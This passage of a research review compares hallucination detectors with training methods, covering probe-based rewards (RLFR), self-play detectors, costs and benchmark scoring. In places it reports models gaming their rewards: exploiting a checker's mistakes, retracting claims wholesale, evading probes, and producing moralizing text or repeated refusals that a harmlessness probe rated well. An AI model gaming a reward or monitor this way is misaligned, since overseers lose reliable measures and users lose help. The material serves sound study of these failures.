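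The automatic Wikipedia checker that produced the counts in the table also ranked the texts for one of the methods, so that method could have improved its results by exploiting the checker's mistakes. To find out, the researchers paid people to check answers from Llama-1. On biographies, training with the Wikipedia check raised accuracy by 26 percentage points according to the people and 25 according to the checker. On medical answers, the gain was 18 points according to the people and 27 according to the checker. Most of the improvement was real, but the checker overstated it in medicine.

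### Teaching a model to repair its own claims

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes as the detector and trained a model to repair its doubtful claims, a method they call reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR). They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open 12-billion-parameter assistant model from Google, on prompts from the dataset that Obeso and colleagues used for their entity probes.

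To create labels, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, extracted about five million checkable claims from Gemma's answers and looked each one up on the web twice. It found 65% of the claims supported and 23% unsupported. For the rest, it lacked information or the two checks disagreed. The researchers then trained four probes, each a small neural network that reads Gemma's hidden states. The system works as follows:

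1. A localization probe marks where each checkable claim begins and ends.
2. A classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is false and flags it if the probability is at least 0.7.
3. The model looks at the flagged claim again and chooses to maintain, retract or correct it, then writes a short passage that does so.
4. One probe grades corrections and another grades retractions. Their scores serve as the reward.

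Before training, Gemma was bad at this. It maintained 39% of the false claims, and only 15% of its attempted corrections fixed the error. Retractions are easier because the model only has to withdraw the right detail, and 69% of them succeeded. A model that simply maximized its reward might therefore retract everything. The reward formulas counteract this:

$$r_{\text{correct}} = \text{clip}(p_{\text{fixed}}), \qquad r_{\text{retract}} = 0.65 \times \text{clip}(p_{\text{retracted}} - \lambda)$$

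Here $p_{\text{fixed}}$ and $p_{\text{retracted}}$ are the probes' estimated probabilities of success, and "clip" keeps a value between 0.1 and 0.95. The penalty $\lambda$ starts at zero and grows whenever retractions make up more than 40% of the repairs. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, a retraction with a probability of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.46, and a correction with a probability of 0.6 gets 0.60. Maintaining the claim or repairing it vaguely gets zero, and an unreadable repair gets a reward of −0.2.

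The training runs show why the penalty was necessary. After 60 steps, the model properly retracted half of the false claims that the detector caught but corrected only 3%, fewer than before training. At step 360, it retracted 36% and corrected 17%.

A reward also has to differ between samples. RLFR compares 32 repairs of the same claim, so the model would learn nothing from a probe that gave them all the same score. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which used probes to reward a model for writing useful practice tasks, found that even an accurate probe gives almost no training signal if it scores every sample alike. Semantic entropy in its usual form would have this problem as a reward, because all the answers to a question share one score.

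During training, the probes use the hidden states of an unchanged copy of the original Gemma as it reads the text written by the model being trained. That model can therefore raise its reward only by writing something different, not by changing how it represents the same text internally.

### Where the 58% reduction comes from

On 999 test prompts, RLFR reduced false claims by 58%. This figure uses best-of-32 sampling, in which the model writes 32 repairs for each flagged claim, picks the action used in most of them, and keeps the repair with the highest probe score. The table breaks down the reduction, using averages over three training runs.

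| What the count includes | False claims per answer | Share of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, without the detector | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model, with repairs inserted into the text as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| The same, after crediting the repairs themselves | 7.4 | 13 points |

If the developer switches the detector off after training, only the first 10 points remain. Those points are a side effect, because the reward applied to the repairs and not to the original answers.

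The largest part comes from what the model writes after a repair. Once the model withdraws a false birthplace, it is less likely to invent a school there. Chakrabarti measured this kind of snowballing, where one false claim leads to another. The repairs may also make the model generally more cautious, since it made about 59 claims per answer with them and 63 without. Much of this effect needs no training. *Features as Rewards*, a blog post from Goodfire, where the researchers work, reports that inserting the original model's own repairs reduced later false claims by 25%.

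Prasad and colleagues also published results for each run with a single repair per flagged claim. Applying their formula to those results separates the effect of training from the effect of the detector:

| Reduction in false claims | No detector | Repairs listed separately | Repairs inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 6% | 31% |
| Trained model | 10% | 31% | 57% |

The detector alone reduces false claims by 31%, and training alone reduces them by 10%. Together they reduce them by 57%, more than the sum of the two, because training mainly improves how the model responds when the detector flags something. Writing 32 repairs instead of one adds only about one percentage point to the reduction.

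When the text includes the trained model's repairs, the detector still catches only 56% of the false claims (recall), though 85% of its flags are correct (precision). Of every 100 false claims the model writes in this setting, the system misses 44, handles 24 badly, properly retracts 20 and corrects 12. Few users would be able to tell a missed claim from one that the model "corrected" to another false statement.

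Before training, Gemma maintained between 29% and 44% of the true claims that the detector wrongly flagged. After training, it maintained almost none, probably because maintaining a claim never earned a reward. The system therefore withdraws or replaces about one true claim per answer. Each of these cases is counted as a new error in the 58% figure.

### Side effects and a shared grader

The trained model made about as many claims as the original (63.4 per answer without inserted repairs, against 63.6), so it did not reduce its false claims by saying less. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. The trained model scored within one point of the original on nine of ten standard benchmarks, but fell from 69.2 to 67.2 on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. The mathematics result is weak evidence, because the test set-up gave the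 original model only 23% on a benchmark where its published score is 84%. Repeated repairs also occasionally made the text degenerate.

A more serious limitation is that Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the claims used to train the probes and judged the final results. If Gemini wrongly rejects certain true claims, the probes learn to reject them too, and the evaluation counts their removal as a success. Prasad and colleagues audited the labels by hand, but the 58% figure still depends on Gemini's judgments. Human checks of the finished answers, as in Tian and colleagues' work, would be better evidence.

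Both issues, the dependence on repairs and the shared grader, also appear in work on aerial and satellite images. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing*, trained models to answer questions about such images. For each question, a detector with 2 billion parameters reads the image, the correct answer and the model's response, then describes anything that the image doesn't support. The model uses this description to revise its response. If its answer was wrong, it rewrites everything. If the answer was right but the reasoning was not, it rewrites only the reasoning. The reward is

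$$R = 0.4\,R_{\text{answer}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{faithful}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{improved}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{safe}}$$

The detector supplies the second and third terms, which score how faithful the final response is to the image and how much the revision helped. The last term penalizes revisions that turn a right answer into a wrong one. Because 40% of the weight depends on the answer key, a model can't earn a high reward from the detector's scores alone.

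Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose by 11.6 points for a model with 0.8 billion parameters, 5.9 points for one with 4 billion and 3.3 points for one with 9 billion. However, most of the gain for the two smaller models came from earlier fine-tuning on worked examples. Reinforcement learning added only 2.5 points for the 0.8-billion model and 2.8 for the 4-billion model. The largest model's accuracy on one benchmark fell from 62.1 to 57.5.

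These benchmarks measure right answers, not hallucinations. Liu and colleagues report hallucination rates for the smallest model, but they measured them with the same detector that supplied the reward, on hard questions from the training set. The share of first drafts with a hallucination fell only from about 90% to 80%, while the share of final responses with one fell below 10%. Training updated the model only on its final response, which may explain why the drafts improved so little. The detector also saw the correct answer, which isn't available when a user asks a new question.

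### Why rewarding a score can spoil it

A detector's score is useful because it usually correlates with truth in the text the developer tested it on. Using the score as a reward trains the model to produce whatever text scores best, which will include some true text and some false text that the detector misses. As with optimizing any imperfect measure, the false text can matter more as the model is optimized more strongly for the score.

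Suppose a model makes 100 false claims and a detector catches 60 of them. If training removed exactly those 60, the model would make only 40 false claims, but the detector would catch none of them and would be useless as a check. A developer who looked only at the detector's score would conclude that the model had stopped hallucinating.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) found that a model can learn to evade a probe when training acts directly on the internal states that the probe reads. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model prevents this, but the model can still learn to write text that exploits the probe's score. The same paper used a frozen copy to train models to give less harmful answers, and with extended training they wrote long moralizing passages or refused repeatedly. The probe rated both as harmless, although neither was helpful.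 The equivalent for hallucinations would be a model that learned to retract every claim.

### Whether the detector survives training

RLFR offers evidence on two sets of probes. It used the localization and classification probes to choose which claims to repair, but the reward did not depend on their scores. On the trained model's text without inserted repairs, their precision was 0.88 and their recall was 0.61. The same calculation for the original model gives 0.90 and 0.62, so both fell only slightly.

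With repairs inserted, the detector's recall fell more, from 0.62 for the original model to 0.56 for the trained one, so the remaining errors seem somewhat harder to detect. But there were far fewer of them, and the detector missed 4.2 false claims per answer, compared with 6.6 for the original model on its own. At least by Gemini's count, then, training did not simply replace errors the detector catches with errors it misses.

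The correction and retraction probes are the harder test, because the model had been trained for 360 steps to raise their scores. In one training run, Prasad and colleagues used these probes to pick the best of 32 repairs, applying them to the hidden states of either the trained model or a frozen copy of the original. About 55% of the chosen repairs succeeded with either model's hidden states. A developer can therefore run the trained model without also keeping the original in memory. Goodfire conclude that training changed the model's behaviour much more easily than its internal representations.

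This test shows that the two sources of hidden states work about equally well, but it gives weaker evidence that the probes can still distinguish good repairs from bad ones. Before training, picking the best of 32 repairs raised the success rate from 17% to 31%. After training, the increase was only from 52% to 55%. The trained model's repairs are better to begin with and probably more alike, so there is less to gain from choosing among them. But training may also have removed most of the failures the probes can recognize, leaving failures that they score as successes. Prasad and colleagues say that more optimization could change the outcome.

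Work on other tasks gives mixed results about whether a probe stays accurate as the model trains. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles that ask whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. They rewarded the model for answering "derivable" even without a valid proof. In some runs, the model learned to give that answer almost every time, including when it was wrong. A probe fitted before this training, and not used in the reward, could still read the right answer from the model's hidden states. This is encouraging for detection, because the model still represented the right answer after it had stopped giving it.

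*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that the score of a probe fitted to the original model fell steadily from 0.864 to 0.714 during reinforcement learning on a coding task. The reward didn't involve the probe, so the model wasn't being rewarded for deceiving it. Fitting a new probe at each stage kept the score at 0.792 or higher, so about half of the drop came from using an outdated probe. Even a detector that plays no part in training may therefore need refitting afterwards.

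### Training the detector and its opponent together

If a model's errors change, its detector can change with them. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, trained two copies of the same model against each other on questions that come with a document. The generator writes answers that the document doesn't support, and the detector tries to spot them. The generator's reward depends on $a$, the share of ten attempts in which the detector catches the false answer:

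$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a = 0 \\ 1 - a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A false answer that the detector catches three times out of ten gets a reward of 0.7, and one that it always catches gets 0. An answer that it never catches also gets 0, because the detector can't learn from an example that is too hard. After each round, the detector trains on the generator's new answers.

This reward is easy to exploit because true answers rarely trigger the detector, so a generator can earn a high reward without inventing anything. Yang and colleagues therefore require each response either to leave out the dataset's correct answer or to mention a name that appears in neither the question nor the document. They also penalize refusals and evasive replies. When they removed the requirement, the generator's average reward rose to 1.0, above the 0.9 that the published formula allows with ten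 attempts, and none of the ten responses they checked by hand contained a hallucination. With all the safeguards, the average reward was only 0.29, but nine of ten responses were hallucinated.

The experiments measured how well the detector worked, not whether any model hallucinated less. Detectors were scored by F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. On RAGTruth, a benchmark of model answers based on supplied texts, a detector built on Qwen2.5-7B improved from 70.1 to 74.3 over three rounds. GPT-4o, a much larger but older OpenAI model, scored 74.5. Most of the gain came from catching more hallucinations. Average recall rose from 63% to 72%, while precision fell from 80% to 77%.

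In a separate test with Qwen3-4B on eleven datasets, including a relabelled part of RAGTruth, the detector's average score rose from 82.5 to 83.8 after one round and 84.4 after two. When the researchers kept the generator fixed but gave the detector the same amount of training, its score rose to 83.3 after the first round, then dropped to 73.6 after the second. The detector had kept training on errors from one fixed source and became worse at recognizing others.

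## What does each approach cost, and who can use it?

A developer pays for training once per model version, but for detection every time someone asks a question. Which is cheaper depends on how many questions the model answers before its next update and on the detector, since some detectors multiply the cost of an answer while others add about 1%.

### What sampling adds to each question

Sampling detectors typically need 5 to 10 answers per question, so Kossen and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as ordinary generation. A server can generate the answers in parallel, so the user needn't wait ten times as long, but someone still has to pay for the computing. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tests detectors on small models that run on a user's own device. It uses five samples instead of ten, an amount of computation that someone with a single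 consumer graphics card would tolerate.

The system must then compare the answers. Checking every pair of $K$ answers takes $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 28 for 8 answers, 45 for 10 and 120 for 16. Greedy clustering often needs fewer. For 10 answers, it makes 9 comparisons if they all match and 45 only if they all differ. Testing entailment in both directions doubles these numbers.

These comparisons can cost more than generating the answers. *DENSE* (2026), a paper on AI agents, lists Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview at $0.50 per million tokens read and $3 per million written. Suppose a question takes 100 tokens and an answer takes 50. Each answer then costs $0.0002, and ten extra answers cost $0.002. If the same model judges all 45 pairs of those answers, reading 200 tokens and writing 5 each time, the judgments cost another $0.0052. A small entailment model such as DeBERTa would judge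 the pairs for much less.

Long answers cost far more to check. The claim-by-claim procedure from Farquhar and colleagues needs 18 extra answers per claim, or 1,080 for a biography with 60 claims. One web search per claim would cost $2.10 for the same biography, at the rate of $35 per 1,000 searches that Prasad and colleagues use in their estimates.

### Why probes cost so little

In their OpenHalDet benchmark, Li and colleagues found that gathering the evidence often takes most of a detector's computation. A probe avoids this extra computation because it uses hidden states the model has already computed while writing its answer. In *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026), a probe on Qwen3-14B took 0.0126 seconds per question, about 2% of the 0.64 seconds needed to generate the answer. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that scoring tokens as the model writes them adds at most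 0.6% to the response time. Saving the hidden states from every layer adds 1.0% to 1.9% to the response time on short questions and produces up to 0.93 gigabytes of data for a long answer.

Even elaborate probes are fast. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) tested five designs, and the slowest took 5.62 milliseconds per answer when run in batches, while generating an answer took 4.33 seconds.

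Building an entropy probe takes ten samples per training question, about as many as semantic entropy needs for each user question. A probe trained on 700 questions, as in the tests by Phillips and colleagues, therefore uses less computing overall than semantic entropy after roughly 700 user questions, but it is less accurate. For a falsehood probe, the graded answers can cost more than the computing if people have to write the answer key.

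### Sampling only where it helps

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) reduces the number of samples needed by using a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy. The method starts with a prior distribution over how many meanings the answers to a question usually have, based on 200 training prompts, and updates it after each sample. It also uses the probability of each sampled string. If the model gives the exact string "G12C" a probability of 0.9, that meaning must have a probability of at least 0.9, so the entropy is probably low. The ordinary discrete estimate can't use these probabilities, and it is always zero when there is only one sample.

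The method keeps sampling until the uncertainty in its entropy estimate is low enough, so difficult questions get more samples than easy ones. On average, it needed 59% as many samples as the standard method for the same AUROC, or about six instead of ten. The advantage is largest when there are few samples. For Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.737 with two samples per question, compared with 0.670 for discrete semantic entropy. With five samples, it was 0.763 compared with 0.734. For a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, the difference with five samples was only 0.691 to 0.688. Because the method checks after each sample whether to draw another, it can't generate them all in parallel, so the user could wait longer even though the total computation falls.

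In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) instead limit how often they use a second model. Their system draws ten answers from the first model and measures how much they disagree. It accepts the answer if disagreement is low and flags it if disagreement is high. If disagreement is in between, the system draws ten answers from a second model, the verifier, and checks whether the two models agree.

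When Llama-3-70B was the verifier and checked every question, AUROC rose by 0.07 to 0.10, depending on the dataset. Calling the verifier on 72% to 86.5% of questions kept 95% of that gain, and calling it on 40% to 49% kept 70%.

These savings apply only to the verifier. If one answer from a 7-billion-parameter model takes 1 unit of compute, ten take 10 units, and ten from a 70-billion-parameter verifier take about 100. Calling the verifier on 72% of questions lowers the average total from 110 units to 82, still about eight times the compute needed to sample the first model alone. Using a smaller verifier saves more. Xue and colleagues got good results with little compute from Mixtral, which has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion for each token.

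### What an agreement reward adds to training

Sampling multiple answers per question takes a lot of compute at inference, but reinforcement learning with GRPO already samples a group of answers to each training question. An agreement reward can use the same group, so the only extra computation is judging whether the answers agree.

CSR, which rewards agreement among right answers and disagreement among wrong ones, uses eight answers per question. Yu and colleagues needed up to 36 judgments per question, 8 to grade the answers and 28 to compare them, or up to 360,000 for all 10,000 training questions. In a timed run on Llama, judging took 33% of the total time. Training on correctness alone with the same judge would still need the 8 grades. If every judgment takes equally long, the comparisons made training about 35% slower than it would have been with grading alone.

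The whole run still fitted on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor, because the researchers trained small adapters instead of the full model. A shorter run might be enough, because in a test on Qwen, ECE fell from about 0.29 after 1,000 questions to 0.13 after 4,000, and further training lowered it by only about 0.01.

Yu and colleagues also tried comparing answers by word overlap instead of with the judge model. Two answers count as equivalent if their F1 score, twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both, reaches a threshold. The threshold is 0.50 for Llama and Mistral and 0.80 for Qwen. With this test, neither training nor detection needs the judge model to compare answers, but grading still uses it.

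Calibration barely changed, with average ECE within 0.01 of the original on all three models. Average AUROC fell by 0.023 on Llama, 0.052 on Qwen and 0.062 on Mistral. The drop was small on HotpotQA, where most answers are names, but reached 0.149 for Qwen on MS MARCO, where answers are full sentences. Word overlap treats "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" as different answers because they score only 0.29. It can also treat answers that differ in one crucial word as equivalent. "The target is KRAS G12C" and "The target is KRAS G12D" share four of their five words and score 0.80.

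### The price of checking facts during training

A reward for factual accuracy in long answers is much more expensive, because someone or something has to check each claim. RLFR avoids most of this cost by using probes to grade the model's repairs of its own false claims. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on computing rewards for the first 300 training steps. They estimate that Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much. That estimate equals the fee for 9.8 million searches at $35 per 1,000, so it seems to leave out the charge for the text Gemini reads and writes.

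The $3,818 doesn't include the cost of building the two reward probes, which were trained on about 660,000 repairs that Gemini graded with web search available. If each grading took one search, the search fees alone would come to about $23,000, and the probes would be about 13 times cheaper than Gemini instead of 90 times. The developer could reuse the probes for another training run on the same model, which would raise the ratio again.

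The researchers also had Gemini check about 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, to train the detector that selects claims for repair. At one search per batch, that would add about $35,000. A developer who used Gemini as the reward would need this detector too, so its cost doesn't affect the comparison.

### When training pays for itself

If training makes a detector unnecessary, the developer eventually recovers its cost. The number of queries this takes is

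$$N = \frac{\text{added training cost}}{\text{detection cost saved per query}}$$

Suppose training costs $3,000 and removes the need for one of the detectors below. The first two rows use the token counts and Gemini prices from the earlier example. The third row assumes that GPT-5.5 writes the answers and Gemini still judges them. *DENSE* lists GPT-5.5's prices as ten times higher than Gemini's. The last row assumes that a probe adds 2% to the cost of an answer at Gemini prices.

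| Detector replaced | Cost per query | Queries to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Ten samples, Gemini as judge | $0.0072 | 420,000 |
| Ten samples, judging almost free | $0.002 | 1.5 million |
| Ten samples from a more expensive model, Gemini as judge | $0.025 | 120,000 |
| Probe | $0.000004 | 750 million |

Training can therefore be cheaper than sampling for a busy service, but it will almost never be cheaper than a probe. A developer who replaces the model every six months would need about 2,300 queries a day to reach the break-even point of 420,000 before each replacement.

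The calculation holds only if the trained model needs no detector. Methods such as fine-tuning on refusals, R-Tuning and Rewarding Doubt come closest, because they teach a model to decline or state its confidence within a single answer. They still miss some errors, so a developer who needs to catch those still has to run a detector.

Generating one answer can take more tokens than generating several short ones. On Qwen, Yu and colleagues counted 641 tokens per question for one RLCR answer, which includes written reasoning, and 199 for all 16 short answers from CSR. Rewarding Doubt, which adds only a number to its answer, used 300. On Llama and Mistral, Rewarding Doubt used less than half as many tokens as CSR. These counts leave out the 120 comparisons that CSR needs with 16 samples.

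CSR doesn't meet the condition, because a detector still has to sample the trained model. The detector may need fewer samples, since its AUROC on HotpotQA was almost the same with 8 as with 16. At the prices in the first row of the table, going from ten samples to eight would save $0.0024 per query, so it would take about 1.3 million queries to recover the cost of a $3,000 training run. CSR also makes warnings more accurate, which is a stronger reason to pay for it.

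RLFR doesn't meet the condition either, because most of its reduction in false claims depends on the detector. EMPO and TTRL also don't meet it, because they can leave errors that no longer show up as disagreement.

### Who has the necessary access

Someone who uses a model through a company's online interface can usually see only its text. Li and colleagues use the term "black-box" for detectors that need only this text. These include discrete semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT and asking the model for its confidence. The method of Xue and colleagues is also black-box, although it needs a second model and graded questions to set its thresholds. Gray-box methods, such as the estimate by Ciosek and colleagues, need token probabilities, which some providers don't supply. White-box methods, including probes, need the model's hidden states, so in practice the user must run the model or rely on whoever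 does.

Li and colleagues found that more access raised the best achievable detection performance but did not reliably improve results across tasks and models.

People without access to the model that wrote the answer can also use probes. *Grounding Probes* (2026) runs the text through a separate open model, the observer, and applies the probe to the observer's hidden states. This took 60 to 198 milliseconds on an A100, while sampling takes seconds. The cross-model probe from Tan and colleagues is similar but normally also needs the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer.

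Retraining requires the model's weights or a provider that offers fine-tuning. A basic fine-tuning service that accepts example answers is enough to teach a model to refuse or hedge. CSR requires more control because the reward for each answer depends on the other answers in its group, so a service that grades answers one at a time can't calculate that reward. RLFR requires the weights and the hidden states.

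| Method | Access | Labels | After a model update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | Text | Graded answers to set a threshold | Check the threshold |
| Bayesian estimate | Text and token probabilities | The same, plus unlabelled prompts | Refit the starting belief, check the threshold |
| Entropy probe | Hidden states | The same as for the Bayesian estimate | Sample again and refit |
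| Falsehood probe | Hidden states | Graded answers for training | Grade new answers and refit |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | Weights or a fine-tuning service | None for the targets, some to set a threshold | Sample again and retrain |
| CSR | Weights and control of the reward | An answer key | Retrain and check the threshold |
| RLFR | Weights and hidden states | Claims and repairs checked on the web | Refit the probes and retrain |

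A provider can also change the model behind an online interface, which a customer can't prevent. With a sampling detector, the customer only has to grade some new answers and check the threshold. A customer who paid for fine-tuning may have to pay again, because the provider may not transfer the changes to the new model.

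## How can the two be compared fairly, and do their gains hold elsewhere?

A fair comparison should count the false answers that reach users as well as the resources each method uses, but published results rarely make this possible. Studies of detectors usually keep the model fixed and report AUROC. Training changes the model's answers, and therefore the errors a detector has to find. If training removes the errors that were easiest to detect, AUROC can fall even though users receive fewer false answers.

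### Counting the errors that reach users

A hypothetical model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong. A detector catches 70% of the errors but also flags 10% of the right answers, and the system withholds everything the detector flags. Users then receive 90 wrong answers and 630 right ones.

Suppose the developer instead trains the model to decline questions when it is uncertain. The model then declines 200 questions it would have got wrong and 50 it would have got right, so users receive 100 wrong answers and 650 right ones.

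The developer could also run a detector on the trained model. The remaining errors are probably harder to spot, so suppose the detector catches only 40% of them and again flags 10% of the right answers. The table compares all four systems.

| System | Right answers delivered | Wrong answers delivered | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 700 | 300 | 0 |
| Original model with detector | 630 | 90 | 280 |
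| Trained model | 650 | 100 | 250 |
| Trained model with detector | 585 | 60 | 355 |

The second detector has a much lower AUROC than the first, with 0.65 on the trained model compared with 0.80 on the original. When a detector gives only a yes or a no, its AUROC is the average of the share of errors it catches and the share of right answers it doesn't flag. Yet users see the fewest errors when the second detector checks the trained model.

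That system also gives them the fewest right answers, so the error count alone doesn't show that it is the best of the four.

### Comparing systems at the same coverage

Coverage is the share of questions that get an answer, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The original model has 100% coverage and 30% risk, and adding the detector changes these to 72% and 12.5%. Plotting risk against coverage at different detector thresholds produces a risk-coverage curve. At any given coverage, the system with the lower risk is better.

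A detector or a stated confidence produces a curve of risk against coverage, because the developer can choose the threshold later. Fine-tuning on refusals usually produces a single point, because the developer chose the threshold when creating the training targets. In the example, the trained model's point is 75% coverage and 13.3% risk.

That point isn't directly comparable with the original model and its detector, which answer only 72% of the questions. The developer could bring the trained model down to 72% by running its detector on a random two sevenths of its answers. This would withhold about 30 more answers, 11 of them wrong, and leave 89 errors. The original model with its detector leaves 90 errors, so training and detection are about equally good here.

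The trained model with its detector answers 64.5% of the questions and makes 60 errors. To match both figures, the original model's detector would have to withhold another 75 answers, 30 of them wrong. That is possible, since 75% of the answers it has already flagged were wrong. The example doesn't include the full curve, which is needed to tell whether combining the two methods is better than using a stricter threshold on the original model.

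A fair measure is the number of wrong answers delivered per 1,000 questions when both methods have the same coverage and use the same compute per question. That compute should include extra samples, comparisons between answers and a share of the training.

Some researchers average over the whole curve instead, as Yu and colleagues did for CSR, the training method that rewards agreement only among right answers. This avoids choosing a coverage level, but it gives weight to levels that nobody would use, such as answering only 5% of questions, however accurately.

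### Why many tests reward guessing

Both approaches lower a system's score on most standard tests. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scoring guide may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

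If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. Kalai and colleagues show that under this scoring, declining is never the best choice, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Rewarding only correct answers during training creates the same incentive to guess.

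Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the rule in the question. The instructions name a confidence level $t$ and tell the model to answer only if it is more confident than that. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

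The average score from answering is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.9$ the penalty is 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure would lose 1 point on average by answering, and one that is 95% sure would gain 0.5. At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points, although the paper lists it as 2.

The choice of $t$ decides which of the four systems in the invented example scores highest:

| System | $t = 0$ | $t = 0.5$ | $t = 0.75$ | $t = 0.9$ |
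|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 700 | 400 | −200 | −2,000 |
| Original model with detector | 630 | 540 | 360 | −180 |
| Trained model | 650 | 550 | 350 | −250 |
| Trained model with detector | 585 | 525 | 405 | 45 |

With no penalty, every safeguard lowers the score. At $t = 0.5$, the trained model does best, and at the two higher levels, adding a detector to it raises the score. A better test would let each system adjust to the stated $t$. A detector could move its threshold, but a model fine-tuned on fixed refusals might not be able to adjust.

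Kalai and colleagues recommend stating $t$ in the instructions because a hidden penalty would favor whichever model happened to suit it. They also want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench, instead of adding more hallucination tests. They think a few specialized tests can't outweigh many popular ones that reward guessing.

The paper also explains why models would make such errors even if their training data contained none. Suppose someone uses a base model's probabilities to sort statements into valid ones and errors, with half of each in the mix. Writing only valid statements is at least as hard as this sorting task, and the model's error rate when it writes is at least

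$$2 \times (\text{sorting error rate}) - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $|V|/|E|$ is the ratio of possible valid statements to possible errors. It is tiny for birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which ordinary pretraining keeps small. If the model misclassifies 10% of the statements, it will therefore write errors at least about 20% of the time. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training data.

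Such errors are often confabulations. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. Semantic entropy would flag this question.

The bound applies to calibrated base models, so it doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise wrote "I don't know" would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of the work, makes the same point and adds that accuracy can't reach 100% because some questions have no available answer.

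The review of benchmarks is good evidence that the incentive to guess exists, but it doesn't measure how much hallucination the incentive causes. A developer can accept a lower score on those tests and train a model to decline to answer.

### What public leaderboards measure

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that does take abstention into account, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes the results. The benchmark's main score, the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. Refusals neither raise nor lower it, and a wrong answer lowers it as much as a right answer raises it, which matches the penalty at $t = 0.5$.

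The benchmark also has a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that aren't correct, including refusals. In the invented example, the trained model gives 100 wrong answers and declines 250 questions, so its hallucination rate is 29%, although only 13% of its answers are wrong. The original model never declines, so its rate is 100%.

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, the best models scored only slightly above 0 on the index. Anthropic's models led mainly because of their low hallucination rates, while the scores of OpenAI's and xAI's models depended more on accuracy. A later Artificial Analysis leaderboard listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, with 57% of answers right, and xAI's Grok 4.20 as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. Newer frontier models have since appeared, so these figures are more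 useful for understanding the measures than for judging the current state of the art.

A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model is useful. On another leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, whose name indicates about a billion parameters. A model can get a rate that low by declining almost every question it can't answer, even if it can answer very few.

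Abstention now also counts in a widely used general ranking. Raschka reports in *AA Intelligence Index* that version 5.0 of the company's overall index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to the non-hallucination rate. If that rate is 100% minus the hallucination rate, the original model in the example would earn 7.0 of the 15 available points, and each of the other three systems would earn about 10.1. Adding a safeguard would therefore raise a model's score on this part of the index, but the score would be nearly the same whether the safeguard was training, detection or both.

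HalluHard tests longer exchanges, starting from 950 questions about legal cases, research, medicine and programming, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions each time. The benchmark counts plausible statements without supporting evidence as hallucinations, so its rate measures what models wrote, not how they behaved when they didn't know the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, hallucinating in about 30% of cases with web search and 60% without it. GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated in 38.2% of cases with web search. Newer models have replaced both.

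A rate of 17% on AA-Omniscience and one of 30% on HalluHard have different denominators, so it would be a mistake to rank models by comparing them. Neither benchmark shows which training method produced a result. A low rate could come from more knowledge, training on refusals or instructions to be cautious, and only the developer would know.

### Detectors on other tasks and models

A detector that works on trivia may not work on summaries or code. In OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues tested detectors on 17 datasets, giving each detector the same prompts, answers and labels. Four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters wrote the answers. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B. The falsehood probe is a small neural network called SAPLMA, and the version of SelfCheckGPT in the table uses an entailment model to look for contradictions between samples.

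| Detector | Question answering | Summaries | Mathematics | Code | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
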